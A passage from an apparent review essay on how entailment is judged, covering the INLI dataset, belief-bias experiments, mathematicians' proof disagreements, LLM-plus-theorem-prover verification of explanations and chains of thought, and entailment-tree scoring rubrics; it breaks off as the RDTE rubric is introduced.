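Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025), in *Entailed Between the Lines*, instead divided entailments into explicit and implied. In their dataset, INLI, an explicit entailment follows from the premise's wording and grammar. An implied entailment takes a further mental step, such as reasoning logically, using world knowledge or working out what a speaker means. For example, Diane asks Sophie whether she would like to go to a party, and Sophie replies that she is too tired. The explicit entailment is that Sophie claims to be too tired, and the implied one is that she would prefer not to go.

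These two labels do not correspond to the strict and typical-reader standards. Havaldar and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that implied entailments include both implicatures and some true entailments. The conclusion that a woman with octuplets and six other children has 14 children would count as implied because it requires arithmetic. The much less certain conclusion about Sophie, who may be longing to go to the party, would also count as implied.

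Explicit entailments can also fail the strict standard. In one example, Alex tells a shop assistant that he needs to buy a bag, and the hypothesis that he needs to buy one for his groceries is labelled an explicit entailment. Under the strict standard, a person's claim doesn't entail that the claim is true. Alex might be wrong, perhaps because he already has a bag in his coat.

Havaldar and colleagues built the data mostly with Google's Gemini-Pro model, which turned 10,000 items from existing collections of indirect answers and social norms into premises with implied entailments. The model then altered each implied entailment to produce an explicit one, a neutral hypothesis and a contradiction, for 40,000 pairs in total. The six researchers checked 200 of these, with three people judging each. Their kappa was 0.711, and the majority judgment matched the intended label 93.5% of the time.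 All six were specialists who had discussed practice examples together, so their agreement shows that the distinction can be taught, but not that ordinary readers would make it the same way.

They then tested whether models trained on older datasets would accept the new hypotheses:

| Training data | Explicit entailments accepted | Implied entailments accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 94.3% | 50.0% |
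| MultiNLI | 96.5% | 52.8% |

Havaldar and colleagues interpret the low scores on implied entailments as a failure to understand implication. But a strict checker would be correct to reject some of these hypotheses, and the overall score does not distinguish a model that missed the arithmetic from one that reasonably rejected the hypothesis about Sophie. After training on INLI, the best model identified 88.5% of the implied entailments.

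The researchers suggest that the older models did badly because their training data contained so few implied entailments. They trained another model to tell implied entailments from explicit ones, and it classified only 9.3% of SNLI and 3.7% of MultiNLI as implied. But Bowman had found that 17 of his 100 SNLI pairs were entailments that needed world knowledge, which should make them implied by definition. His sample was small, but the 9.3% may be a share of the entailments only, which would make the gap larger. The model probably counted many commonplace inferences, such as the one about the snow angel, as explicit.

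### What the extra labels cost

Kalouli and colleagues estimate that giving two labels takes about one and a half times as long as giving one. Most of the extra time is spent on pairs where the two labels are the same, because nobody knows in advance which pairs will differ. Havaldar and colleagues avoided most of the labour by using a model, but people checked only one in 200 of the resulting pairs. They also warn that readers from one culture may draw an implied entailment that readers from another would not, so a single label may not be enough even for implied entailment.

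A checker still learns less from two labels than from a written premise. If the tomato pair is labeled neutral by logic and an entailment by common sense, she knows that something is missing, but she has to work out for herself that it is the shape of the pieces. Whether the shape matters depends on the next step in the argument. It makes no difference if the woman is preparing a salad, but it does if the writer then claims that she has round slices for a sandwich.

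## Experiments in which people judge the same argument under both instructions

When Kalouli and colleagues asked ten people to label the same sentences as a judge and as a person on the street, many of the labels changed. But ordinary sentences have no agreed correct labels, so nobody could check whether the people answering as judges had applied the strict standard correctly. Psychologists have made similar comparisons using arguments whose validity can be checked with elementary logic. Their experiments show how often people accept a conclusion that doesn't follow, even when told to accept only conclusions that do.

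### Arguments about mud, birds and campfires

Rips (2001), in *Two Kinds of Reasoning*, had people judge the same arguments either for deductive correctness, the strict standard, or for inductive strength, which is closer to the typical-reader standard. One argument went from "Jill rolls in the mud and Jill gets clean" to "Jill rolls in the mud", which is deductively correct because the conclusion repeats part of the premise. Another went from "Jill rolls in the mud" to "Jill rolls in the mud and Jill gets dirty", which describes what usually happens but is not deductively correct.

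People who judged correctness accepted arguments of the first kind more often, while people who judged strength preferred the second kind. The latter preference is strange because a conclusion that repeats part of the premise is certain if the premise is true, so even someone who requires only high probability would be wrong to reject it. These participants were probably judging whether the story made sense.

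Rips tested the idea that people place every argument on a single scale, from worthless to completely convincing, and that a stricter instruction only raises the threshold for acceptance. If so, whichever of two arguments is accepted more often under one instruction should also be accepted more often under the other. The results did not fit this prediction, and he concluded that people have distinct ways of evaluating arguments.

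Heit and Rotello (2005), in *Are There Two Kinds of Reasoning?*, saw a way that the single-scale account could still be correct. People judging strength may have added the missing premise that rolling in the mud tends to make people dirty, while people judging correctness left it out, so that the two groups were placing different arguments on the same scale. To prevent this, Heit and Rotello replaced the content with letters, so "Jill rolls in the mud" became "Jill does D". They asked 40 Warwick undergraduates whether each premise, if true, "necessarily" made the conclusion true, and another 40 whether it made the conclusion "plausible".

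A second experiment, with 48 people in each group, used arguments about categories. A valid one was "All birds have property C, therefore all robins have property C". The invalid ones went from robins to birds.

| Arguments | Question | Valid arguments accepted | Invalid arguments accepted | Average d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Necessarily true? | 89% | 22% | 1.68 |
| Letters | Plausible? | 93% | 55% | 0.93 |
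| Categories | Necessarily true? | 92% | 24% | 1.69 |
| Categories | Plausible? | 88% | 57% | 0.78 |

The last column gives d′, a measure of how well people told valid arguments from invalid ones. It is calculated as d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of valid arguments a person accepts and F is the share of invalid ones. The function z converts a percentage into a distance along a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 98% about 2. A person who accepts 84% of the valid arguments and 16% of the invalid ones therefore scores about 2. Anyone who accepts both kinds equally often scores 0, however strict or lenient they are.

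If a stricter instruction only raised the threshold for accepting an argument, d′ would stay the same. In the second experiment, the people judging plausibility accepted 57% of the invalid arguments. If they had become cautious enough to accept only 24%, the simplest version of the single-scale model predicts that they would have accepted only about 60% of the valid ones. The group with the strict instruction accepted 92% of the valid arguments, so the instruction made people more accurate as well as more cautious.

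The strict group still accepted more than one in five invalid arguments, about the same as the 20% that Rips had found. Rips had also tried three wordings of each instruction, and the wording made no difference. The strict group was slightly less willing to accept that what is true of all birds is true of penguins (89%) than that it is true of robins (94%), although penguins are just as certainly birds. The premises did not include the fact that penguins are birds, so readers had to supply it.

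Singmann and Klauer returned to everyday content in 2011. Todorovikj and Ragni, in *Deductive vs. Inductive Instructions*, give an example of the materials. The first premise is "If a campfire goes out, then water has been poured on it", and the second is that a campfire goes out. One group rated from 0 to 100 how valid it was to conclude that someone had poured water on the fire, and the other rated how likely this was. The conclusion is valid but doubtful, since many campfires burn out. If the second premise is instead that someone poured water on the fire, the fire probably went out, but this doesn't follow from the premises.

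Singmann and Klauer ran two experiments, with 40 and 55 people. When they set validity against plausibility, the two instructions affected the ratings so differently that they concluded at least two processes must be involved. Todorovikj and Ragni later tested how well several psychological models could predict each person's ratings. The predictions were off by an average of about 17 points for likelihood ratings and about 29 for validity ratings, possibly because people agree more about what "likely" means than about what "valid" means.

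If a stricter instruction only raises a checker's threshold, she will reject more valid steps along with the invalid ones, and the invalid steps she still passes will be the most convincing. If the instruction makes her switch to another way of reasoning, she can reject a convincing step that doesn't follow and accept an unconvincing one that does. Heit and Rotello's results fit a switch in reasoning better, but the two researchers thought it too early to rule out a single process, and *Memory, reasoning, and categorization* (2014) repeats the warning. A single scale can still explain the results if people who receive the strict instruction also place arguments on it more accurately.

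### Believable and unbelievable conclusions

Readers have no prior opinion about whether Jill does D, but in real arguments they often believe or doubt the conclusion before they look at the premises. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, tested the effect of such prior beliefs. They gave 24 students at Plymouth Polytechnic four passages of about 80 words each, written like articles on current affairs. The students had to assume that everything in a passage was true and answer "yes" only if a given conclusion "necessarily follows".

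In one passage, the premises were that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which few people believe. The conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes is invalid, because the premises allow cigarettes to be the only addictive things, but everyone knows it is true. Across the four topics, 46% of the students accepted valid conclusions that were hard to believe, and 92% accepted invalid ones that were easy to believe.

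Evans and his co-authors ran two more experiments to rule out other explanations:

| Experiment | People | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| 2 | 64 | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| 3 | 32 | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

In the second experiment, some participants saw only the two premises rather than the whole passage, and their answers did not differ significantly from the others'. In the third, the researchers stressed the strict standard by telling people to use the information in the passage and "this information only", and to answer "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion logically followed. They repeated that rule at the end. Participants still accepted two-thirds of the invalid conclusions they found believable.

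Heit and Rotello's participants accepted 22% to 24% of invalid arguments under a strict instruction. In other experiments, people accepted 6% to 13% of invalid arguments whose conclusions they disbelieved, and at least 66% of those whose conclusions they believed. The arguments in the two sets of experiments differ in difficulty, so not all of this difference comes from belief. Still, a checker's error rate on neutral material is a poor guide to how she'll do on an argument whose conclusions she already accepts.

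Most participants also explained their answers aloud. When a valid conclusion was unbelievable, people accepted it in 52 of the 66 cases where they mentioned both premises, and in 22 of the 70 where they did not. When an invalid conclusion was believable, the difference was much smaller. People accepted it in 29 of 44 cases when they mentioned both premises, and in 68 of 92 when they did not. Evans and his co-authors point out that some of these explanations may be rationalisations of an answer already chosen. Still, asking a checker to cite the premises of each step may do more to prevent false rejections than false acceptances.

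The effect is easy to reproduce. *Is clinical, musculoskeletal pain associated with poorer logical reasoning?* (2021) used a short version of the task. Its participants were right 99% of the time when logic and belief agreed and 55% of the time when they conflicted. In the third experiment of 1983, the figures were 97% and 43%.

### A failure of reasoning or a readiness to agree

*The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, by Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, compares two explanations. Under selective scrutiny, people look at the conclusion first and check the logic only if they find it unbelievable. Under misinterpreted necessity, some people may not realise that a conclusion can be compatible with the premises without following from them. For example, the premises about cigarettes are compatible with there being other addictive things, but they don't entail it. A checker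 prone to selective scrutiny needs to examine steps she already agrees with, while one who misinterprets necessity needs to learn what "follows" means.

Both explanations assume that people reason worse about believable conclusions. In the first experiment of 1983, people accepted believable conclusions equally often whether they were valid or not, but accepted 46% of the valid unbelievable ones and only 8% of the invalid unbelievable ones. For nearly three decades, most researchers used such differences in percentages to measure reasoning. Dube and colleagues objected in 2010 that equal differences in percentages need not reflect equal differences in ability. On the scale used to calculate d′, for example, moving from 84% to 98% is about as big a change as moving from 50% to 84%. They argued that believability doesn't affect how well people tell valid from invalid arguments, and only makes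 people readier to say "valid" whether or not the argument is valid.

Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants, all of whom had rated their confidence. They allowed for differences between people and between arguments, which Dube and colleagues had averaged out. They too found that believability did not generally change how well people told valid arguments from invalid ones, though it seemed to do so for some people, depending on their reasoning ability. The original data suggest that people did better with unbelievable conclusions, since the acceptance rates in the third experiment of 1983 give a d′ of about 1.6 for these and 0.9 for believable ones. But that experiment had only 32 participants, so the larger analysis deserves more weight.

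If Dube and colleagues are right, people are no worse at logic when they believe the conclusion. Even so, someone checking an argument will still pass most of the invalid steps that lead to conclusions she believes. Telling her to be stricter in general would make her pass fewer of them, but she would also reject more valid steps, particularly those with surprising conclusions, which she already rejects too often.

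### Better instructions and training

*How to Get Rid of the Belief Bias* (Macchi, Poli and colleagues, 2019) reports that researchers' repeated attempts to reduce belief bias by emphasising logical necessity mostly failed. The exception was an experiment with very long instructions that explained how logic works and what necessity means, in which 83% of participants correctly rejected invalid but believable conclusions.

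Macchi and colleagues suspect that general caution partly explains this, because the instructions also said to reject any conclusion the participant was not "absolutely sure" about. Participants accepted only 75% of valid, believable conclusions, against 92% in the first experiment of 1983. But caution alone would probably have lowered acceptance much further. If participants in the third experiment had only raised their threshold until they rejected 83% of the invalid, believable conclusions, they would have accepted fewer than half of the valid ones. The comparison is rough, since the experiments used different people and materials, but it suggests that the explanation helped people tell valid conclusions from invalid ones.

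Macchi and colleagues think participants often misunderstand what the experimenter wants. The 1983 instructions asked people to assume that the passage was true and also to judge whether the conclusion followed, and someone with no training in logic may not separate truth from validity. A conversational habit makes this worse. A cooperative listener who hears that all flowers fade, that all roses fade, and that all roses are therefore flowers may say "yes" simply because roses are flowers. When Macchi and colleagues reworded the task to make its purpose clearer, accuracy improved greatly. People trained in logic improved too, so at least some of their earlier mistakes must have come from something other than ignorance of the rules.

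Training in logic also helped people distinguish valid from invalid arguments in experiments published in 2020, although a model with a single scale could still account for their answers. But a person can seem sensitive to logic without following it. *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?* (2025) tested people on ordinary arguments and on "pseudo-logical" ones, which only resembled valid or invalid arguments on the surface. Participants judged whether the conclusions were believable, before and after training in deduction. They favoured conclusions that followed logically, but the surface resemblance alone had an effect about three-quarters as large. This is a particular danger with fluent writing, because an author can easily repeat the words of the premises in a conclusion that doesn't follow from them.

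### Mathematicians who disagree about a proof

Manning trusted untrained people to judge everyday inferences, but mathematicians are the obvious people to ask about the strict standard because they check proofs professionally. Studying mathematics is not enough to make someone a good checker. Weber (2008) describes an experiment in which he and Lara Alcock gave a flawed proof to 13 undergraduate mathematics majors. Only six rejected it, and only two of those had a sound mathematical reason. A checker can therefore reach the right verdict without finding the flaw, which is one reason to ask her where it is.

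Professional mathematicians agree closely about ordinary proofs. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 of them to judge five arguments. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) report that more than 98% agreed on three, accepting the typical proofs and rejecting an argument that rested on examples alone. Of the other two, 62% accepted a proof that relied on a computer and 39% accepted one that relied on a picture. The disagreement was about which methods a proof may use, which a mathematician can't settle by reading the proof more carefully.

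Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians whether a short proof in elementary calculus was valid, and found substantial disagreement. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Those who rejected the proof were more confident than those who accepted it, perhaps because they could point to a specific fault, while those who accepted it might have missed one.

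Inglis and colleagues then showed the mathematicians who had accepted the proof a reason others had given for rejecting it. Most did not change their minds, so the disagreement can't have arisen only because they had overlooked the problem. They may have thought that any competent reader could fill the gap, much as two of the RTE-3 experts were willing to assume that Philip Morris owned the brand it made. If so, the mathematicians agreed that a proof must be valid but disagreed about how much reasoning it may leave out.

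## Translating written explanations into logic to test them strictly

Those mathematicians may have filled gaps in an argument themselves. A checker can avoid this by translating every sentence into formal logic and testing whether the conclusion follows from the formulas alone. What she knows then can't affect the result unless she has written it as a formula. Researchers first did this by hand for explanations written by people, and have since built programs that also do it for reasoning written by AI systems.

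### Translating explanations by hand

Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021), in *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, tested explanations from three datasets used to train and evaluate language software. WorldTree explains the answers to science questions in about six sentences, and QASC in two. e-SNLI explains the labels of SNLI pairs, usually in one sentence, and the study used only pairs labelled as entailment.

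For each explanation, they wrote out the premises and a single conclusion. For a multiple-choice question, the conclusion was the question with the correct answer filled in. They then translated every sentence into first-order logic, in which ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is at least one" and → means "if … then". An annotator who researched language processing and computational semantics decided whether the conclusion's formula followed from those of the premises.

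In their worked example, changes in the environment affect all but one of four traits of bean plants, and the correct answer is seed type. The explanation is that seed type is inherited, that inherited characteristics are the opposite of acquired ones, and that an organism's environment affects its acquired characteristics. Most readers would probably find this complete. But if the environment affects acquired characteristics, it may affect inherited ones too. Leaving out the details about plants, the literal translation of the last premise is

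∀c (acquired(c) → affected(c)).

Valentino and colleagues replaced this with ∀c (affected(c) → acquired(c)), so that the environment affects *only* acquired characteristics. The conclusion still didn't follow, because no premise connected a change in the environment to the environment itself. They called this connection a plausible premise that the writer had left out.

They defended reversing the implication as a charitable reading, since everyday generalisations are often vague about direction. But their category for logical errors included illicitly reversed implications, and a less charitable translator could have put the same explanation there. The verdict therefore depended partly on how the translator interpreted the English before applying any logic.

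| Verdict | WorldTree | QASC | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, and every premise needed | 12% | 18% | 31% |
| Valid, but with unneeded premises | 27% | 8% | 31% |
| Missing a plausible premise | 39% | 22% | 18% |
| Logical error | 6% | 18% | 10% |
| No discernible argument | 16% | 35% | 10% |

Of the WorldTree explanations, 39% were valid, compared with 25% in QASC and 63% in e-SNLI. If a checker may supply one plausible premise, the figures rise to 78%, 47% and 80%. In WorldTree, a single missing premise therefore accounts for more of the invalid explanations than all other faults combined.

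The e-SNLI figure overstates the quality of the explanations, because half of the valid ones contained something the argument didn't need. Often the premise already entailed the hypothesis and the explanation just repeated it. One QASC explanation is invalid because it infers that chordates are vertebrates from the fact that both have a closed circulatory system. By the same reasoning, cats would be dogs because both have tails. The dataset's answer is also wrong, since vertebrates are only one group of chordates.

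These percentages are rough. Valentino and colleagues describe samples of 100 explanations per dataset, but the unrounded figures, such as 12.24% and 17.65%, fit totals of 49 and 51. With samples that small, the share of valid explanations could be off by 12 to 14 percentage points. The two annotators also chose the same category for only 70% to 75% of the explanations they both judged, even though they had formulas to consult.

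### Letting a language model translate

Translating by hand is slow and needs trained semanticists. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*, automated the work with a language model and Isabelle, a program that accepts a proof only if every step obeys fixed rules. The language model translates each sentence of the explanation into an axiom, a formula the proof may assume, and turns the premise and hypothesis into a theorem. Isabelle reports errors in the notation, and the model corrects them. The model then drafts a proof, first in English and then in Isabelle's notation, and Isabelle checks it.

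If a step of the proof fails, the model receives the failed step and rewrites the explanation. This can repeat up to ten times. In one example, the premise is that a woman is perusing a photo album and the hypothesis is that there is a lady with a book. The original explanation was that the lady is looking through a photo album, "which is a type of book". The proof failed with this explanation, and it failed again with a version that stated separately that a woman can be called a lady and that a photo album is a type of book. It succeeded after the model added that any woman who peruses a photo album has a book with her. The added sentence is reasonable, but it contains most of the inference that the explanation was supposed to justify.

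Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025) described a second version of the system in *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*. In this version, the model analyses each sentence's grammar before translating it. They also added a test for contradictory axioms, because such axioms would entail every hypothesis. Isabelle tries to prove "False" from the axioms, which is possible only if they contradict each other.

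| Share of explanations that passed | e-SNLI | QASC | WorldTree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation, no revision | 63% | 25% | 39% |
| 2024 system with GPT-4, before and after revision | 36%, 84% | 12%, 55% | 2%, 37% |
| 2024 system with DeepSeek-V3, before and after | 25%, 69% | 4%, 38% | 3%, 31% |
| 2025 system with DeepSeek-V3, before and after | 41%, 95% | 17%, 90% | 7%, 73% |

An explanation passed in these systems if Isabelle proved the theorem. The pass rate did not depend on whether the formulas matched the sentences.

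The human annotators passed 39% of the WorldTree explanations, but the 2024 system passed 2% or 3% before revision. Both teams chose their samples by the same method, so the explanations were probably of similar quality. Quan and colleagues found that low initial rates often came from errors in notation, which stopped Isabelle from finding any proof. When GPT-4 did the translating for a weaker model, Llama2-70b, the share of e-SNLI explanations that the system successfully revised rose from 7% to 65%. A failed proof is therefore weak evidence against an explanation, because the translation may be wrong.

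The rates after revision have a different problem, because they describe explanations that the model rewrote until they passed. Reviewers found nearly all the sentences in the revised explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 true. The exceptions were about 2% of the revised QASC explanations, or one for each model. Most such errors were overgeneralisations, such as "All tetrapods are defined to have four limbs", which is false of snakes. But the reviewers judged the English sentences, whereas Isabelle had used only the formulas.

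### Checking a model's own reasoning

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to chains of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes before answering. The system translates one step at a time into formulas and checks it with a solver, a program that tests whether formulas can be true together. A step passes if the earlier formulas entail it and fails if they contradict it. Otherwise, a language model looks for supporting premises in the source text or in common sense, and the solver checks the step again with those added.

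In one example, the question is whether Charlie, born in 2005 and living with his parent Bob, qualifies for a benefit in 2023. The second step is that he is at most 18 that year. This doesn't follow from his year of birth alone, so the system adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. A rule in the source document gives the benefit to children under 21 who live with a parent, so it follows that Charlie qualifies.

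Feng and colleagues write that if the model had claimed Charlie was at most 15, the added premise would contradict it. But the two are consistent, because the premise makes him at most 18, and a child of 14 would satisfy both limits. The step should still fail, because the claim is unsupported. Readers know that someone born in 2005 was 17 or 18 in 2023, so they can easily read a minimum age into a formula that only sets an upper limit.

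The researchers counted a passed chain as correct if its final answer was right. The last column below is calculated from their published totals:

| Material | Chains passed | Right answers among passed chains | Right answers among failed chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (artificial rules) | 45% | 94% | 61% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 25% | 84% | 80% |
| SARA (tax law) | 15% | 87% | 79% |

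For the artificial rules, an explanation that passes the logical test is a useful sign that the answer is right, but for biomedicine, answers are hardly more likely to be right when the explanation passes. A right answer also doesn't show that the steps were valid, since a model can reach one by bad reasoning.

Most passes depended on the added premises. When the researchers switched off the search for premises, pass rates dropped to about 3% for the artificial rules and biomedicine, and below 1% for tax law. Another language model reviewed the common-sense premises and found 84% to 93% of them acceptable, depending on the dataset. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot guarantee that either the premises or the written chain is correct.

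In *Prove What You Can*, Canoğlu and Qara (2026) avoid adding premises. A language model writes a series of steps and lists what each one relies on, and a prover tests every step separately. The system discards any step it can't prove, without rewriting it or counting it against the model. If the model answered "true" or "false", the system keeps that answer even if it couldn't prove any of the steps. If the model answered "uncertain", the prover tries to settle the question using the original premises and the proved steps.

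Averaged over five models, this method correctly answered 88.4% of problems in FOLIO, a set written by experts, and 78.8% in ProverQA, whose problems need six to nine steps. The best competing method scored 83.1% and 73.9%. Across four datasets, the prover corrected a mistaken "uncertain" 326 times and replaced a correct one with a wrong answer 19 times. These figures again count final answers, so they don't measure how many steps were sound.

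Canoğlu and Qara also describe Decompose-and-Formalise, a 2026 system that builds an entailment tree, an argument in which each statement should follow from those directly below it. The system tests the tree from the bottom up and revises the steps that fail. Other researchers judge such steps by an informal rubric without translating them into logic, as in *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic* (2024).

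### What a prover counts as entailment

A prover can reject an inference that meets the strict standard if the inference depends on what the words mean. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) distinguishes this kind of entailment from formal entailment. "Tom is tall and thin" formally entails "Tom is tall", whatever "tall" and "thin" mean, but "Tom is thin" entails "Tom is not overweight" only because of the meanings of "thin" and "overweight". "Some students managed to pass the exam" suggests that some did not, but this is an implicature and neither kind of entailment.

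The first two inferences both meet the strict standard, since no thin person could be overweight. But a prover treats "thin" and "overweight" as arbitrary symbols, so it rejects the second inference until someone adds an axiom connecting them. An axiom is harmless if it only records what words mean, as "A violin is an instrument" does. An axiom about how people usually behave can be false, but the prover uses it in the same way. Arkoudas and Batzoglou call defining entailment by annotators' perceptions "entailment by democracy", and warn that a model trained on the annotators' labels may learn common mistakes.

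Their own benchmark, ProofGrid, uses no English. Models write, check and complete proofs about meaningless symbols, mostly in a small notation for natural deduction, where each line must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. For example, "A" follows from "A and B". A program finds the first real error in a proof and ignores minor slips in notation. On one of the simpler proof-writing tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%, DeepSeek 3.1 49% and GPT-4.1 35%. On a harder one, o3 scored 22% and o4-mini 6%. These models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

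Models often wrote proofs containing faulty inferences that they rejected when shown them alone, which may be a more lasting result. So it may help to show a model each step of its own argument separately and ask whether it follows. But ProofGrid involves no translation, so a high score doesn't show that a model can turn an English argument into the right formulas.

### One sentence, translated

In 2024 Quan and colleagues gave their language model several sample translations to imitate. One was for "Squirrels typically eat nuts for energy". Without a variable that does no work, the formula is:

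∀x ∀y (Squirrel(x) ∧ Nut(y) → ∃e (Eat(e) ∧ Agent(e, x) ∧ Patient(e, y) ∧ ForEnergy(y, x)))

The variable e stands for an event, the agent is whoever eats, and the patient is whatever gets eaten. The formula means that for every squirrel and every nut, there is an event in which that squirrel eats that nut, and the nut gives the squirrel energy. Suppose Hazel is a squirrel in Leeds and there is a walnut in a sealed jar in Lima. A prover will correctly derive from the formula that Hazel eats the walnut, even though the original sentence doesn't support that conclusion.

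A better translation would be that every squirrel eats at least one nut. This no longer leads to the walnut in Lima, but it still turns "typically" into "every", so one squirrel raised entirely on seeds would make it false. First-order logic has no symbol for "typically", but a translator could write that every *typical* squirrel eats at least one nut, which is closer to the English. Proving that Hazel eats nuts then requires an axiom that Hazel is typical. A system that adds axioms when proofs fail may well add this one, and the step will pass whether or not Hazel is typical. A person has to check whether the formula matches the sentence and whether Hazel is typical, because the prover can't check either.

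### How often translations go wrong

People who examined samples of 100 formal translations from the 2025 system found many errors like the squirrel one, where a formula has the wrong "every" or "some". Isabelle can't detect these errors, so Quan and colleagues had told the language model to look for them. When they removed this check from the version using DeepSeek-V3, final pass rates changed by three points at most, but the share of translations with such errors rose by 6 to 10 points, to 16% for e-SNLI, 35% for QASC and 38% for WorldTree. A pass rate can therefore stay nearly the same while the translations get worse. The samples included failed attempts as well as successful ones, so they don't give the error rate among explanations that passed.

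*FaithformBench* (2026), a test of translations of mathematical reasoning, classifies translation errors by their effect on the verdict. In "error induction", the translation turns a valid step into a false formula, so the step is wrongly rejected. In "silent correction", it turns an invalid step into a true formula, so the step is wrongly accepted. Other changes of meaning count as "semantic drift".

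*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) gives an example of a translation that silently corrects a faulty proof. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The written proof incorrectly factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claims that both factors are nonnegative, although x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. The translation into Lean, a proof-checking language, is a different and correct proof. Lean's acceptance of this proof shows that the theorem is true, but anyone who took it as approval of the written proof would miss two false steps.

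Automatic measures of translation quality can miss large errors. Quan and colleagues turned formulas back into rough English and scored their similarity to the original sentence, with 1 as a perfect match. For "The boy is inside of the building", a complete formula scored 0.93. A formula that included a boy and a building, but did not specify that the boy was inside that building, still scored 0.81.

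*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) uses a more demanding test. Its program derives a sentence's possible meanings from a hand-built grammar of English, without a language model, and a solver checks whether the proposed formula is logically equivalent to any of them. If the grammar isn't enough to decide, the program gives no verdict. When the researchers used the program to filter translations before passing them to a solver, every resulting answer was correct.

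That result has two limits. The tests used mostly artificial sentences, of the kind that Arkoudas and Batzoglou illustrate with "Big people are rough". The program also accepts any meaning the grammar allows, even one the writer didn't intend. "Every student read a book" can mean that each student read a book, possibly a different one, or that they all read the same book. The program accepts a formula for either reading, but only the second entails that two students could discuss the same book. Clark and Katz cite reviews of translated sentences in which up to 48% had more than one legitimate reading, so a checker will often have to use the rest of the argument to work out which one the writer meant.

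## A scoring rubric for steps in entailment trees

A checker who judges the English sentences directly avoids translation errors but still has to decide how much a step may leave out. Researchers who build entailment trees with language models have the same problem on a larger scale, because their programs propose dozens of steps for every statement they try to support. At first the researchers asked crowd workers one simple question about each step, but the workers often disagreed. A later team replaced the question with a long scoring rubric.

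### A small tree and its gaps

An entailment tree leads from statements that the writer takes as given to a single hypothesis. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Entailer*, print a small one that their program wrote to explain its answer to a science question:

- A magnet will stick to a belt buckle, because:
  - Magnets stick to magnetic metals.
  - A belt buckle is sometimes magnetic, because:
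    - A belt buckle is made of metal.
    - Metal is sometimes magnetic.

Most people would probably accept both steps of this tree, but neither meets the strict standard. The first step fails because if every belt buckle were made of brass, which magnets do not attract, the two lowest statements would still be true but no buckle would be magnetic. The final step drops the word "sometimes", so it ignores any brass buckles.

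*Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) introduced EntailmentBank, the first large collection of such trees. It explains the correct answers to 1,840 school science questions in a total of 5,881 steps. Three student annotators wrote the trees, and a different annotator reviewed the steps of each one. The project took about 600 hours of paid work.

The annotators learned that the conclusion of a valid step is one "a person would typically infer", which is the typical-reader standard. But they also had to make only one inference per step and include everything a young child would need to know. Having to write down facts that adults supply without noticing pushed them towards the strict standard. For example, one step includes the premise that a mirror is a kind of reflective object.

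Some gaps remained. One step concludes that sodium chloride is a compound from the premises that a compound consists of two or more chemically combined elements and that sodium chloride consists of two chemically combined elements. This follows if the first premise is a definition. If it only describes compounds, the argument has the same fault as the one that concluded chordates are vertebrates because both have a closed circulatory system.

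### One question for crowd workers

EntailmentBank contains only steps that its annotators thought were good, but training a program to tell good steps from bad ones requires examples of both. Tafjord and colleagues therefore used an early version of their program to generate arguments for wrong answers. One such argument was that a rabbit has six legs because it is an animal and animals have six legs. Three crowd workers judged each of 3,673 such arguments, and three more judged it if there was no majority.

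The workers first marked each premise as true or false. They then judged whether the conclusion would follow if all the premises were true, by imagining they had been convinced of the premises and asking whether they would then believe the conclusion. This separates the truth of the premises from the reasoning, but leaves unclear whether workers should overlook a small gap in the reasoning.

The instructions also warned that the conclusions were meant to be false. In the 1983 experiments on belief bias, people rejected about half of the valid arguments whose conclusions they found hard to believe. The warning may have caused similar errors, although marking the false premises first may have reduced them.

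Clark, Dalvi Mishra and Tafjord (2023), in *BaRDa*, applied the same method to arguments written by GPT-3. They counted a step as valid if a person who accepted the premises would "reasonably conclude" the hypothesis. They concede that this is "somewhat fuzzy" and that sensible people will disagree about some arguments. Their example is the argument that plutonium is dangerous because it is not fissile and is radioactive. The first premise is false and doesn't support the conclusion, and the second supports it only if radioactive substances are dangerous. A single verdict on the argument can't show which of these problems a worker noticed.

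For the final BaRDa dataset, Clark and colleagues kept the crowdsourced steps on which workers agreed most, much as the organisers of the first RTE challenge had done. The published labels are therefore less informative than the raw ones about doubtful steps, which are the steps a checker needs help with.

### The RDTE rubric

Nathaniel Weir, Kate Sanders and colleagues wrote the rubric for *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic* (2024). They call the task Recognizing Decompositional Textual Entailment (RDTE). The annotator sees a question, a hypothesis that might answer it, and two or three premises, then decides whether proving the premises would be enough to prove the hypothesis in that context.

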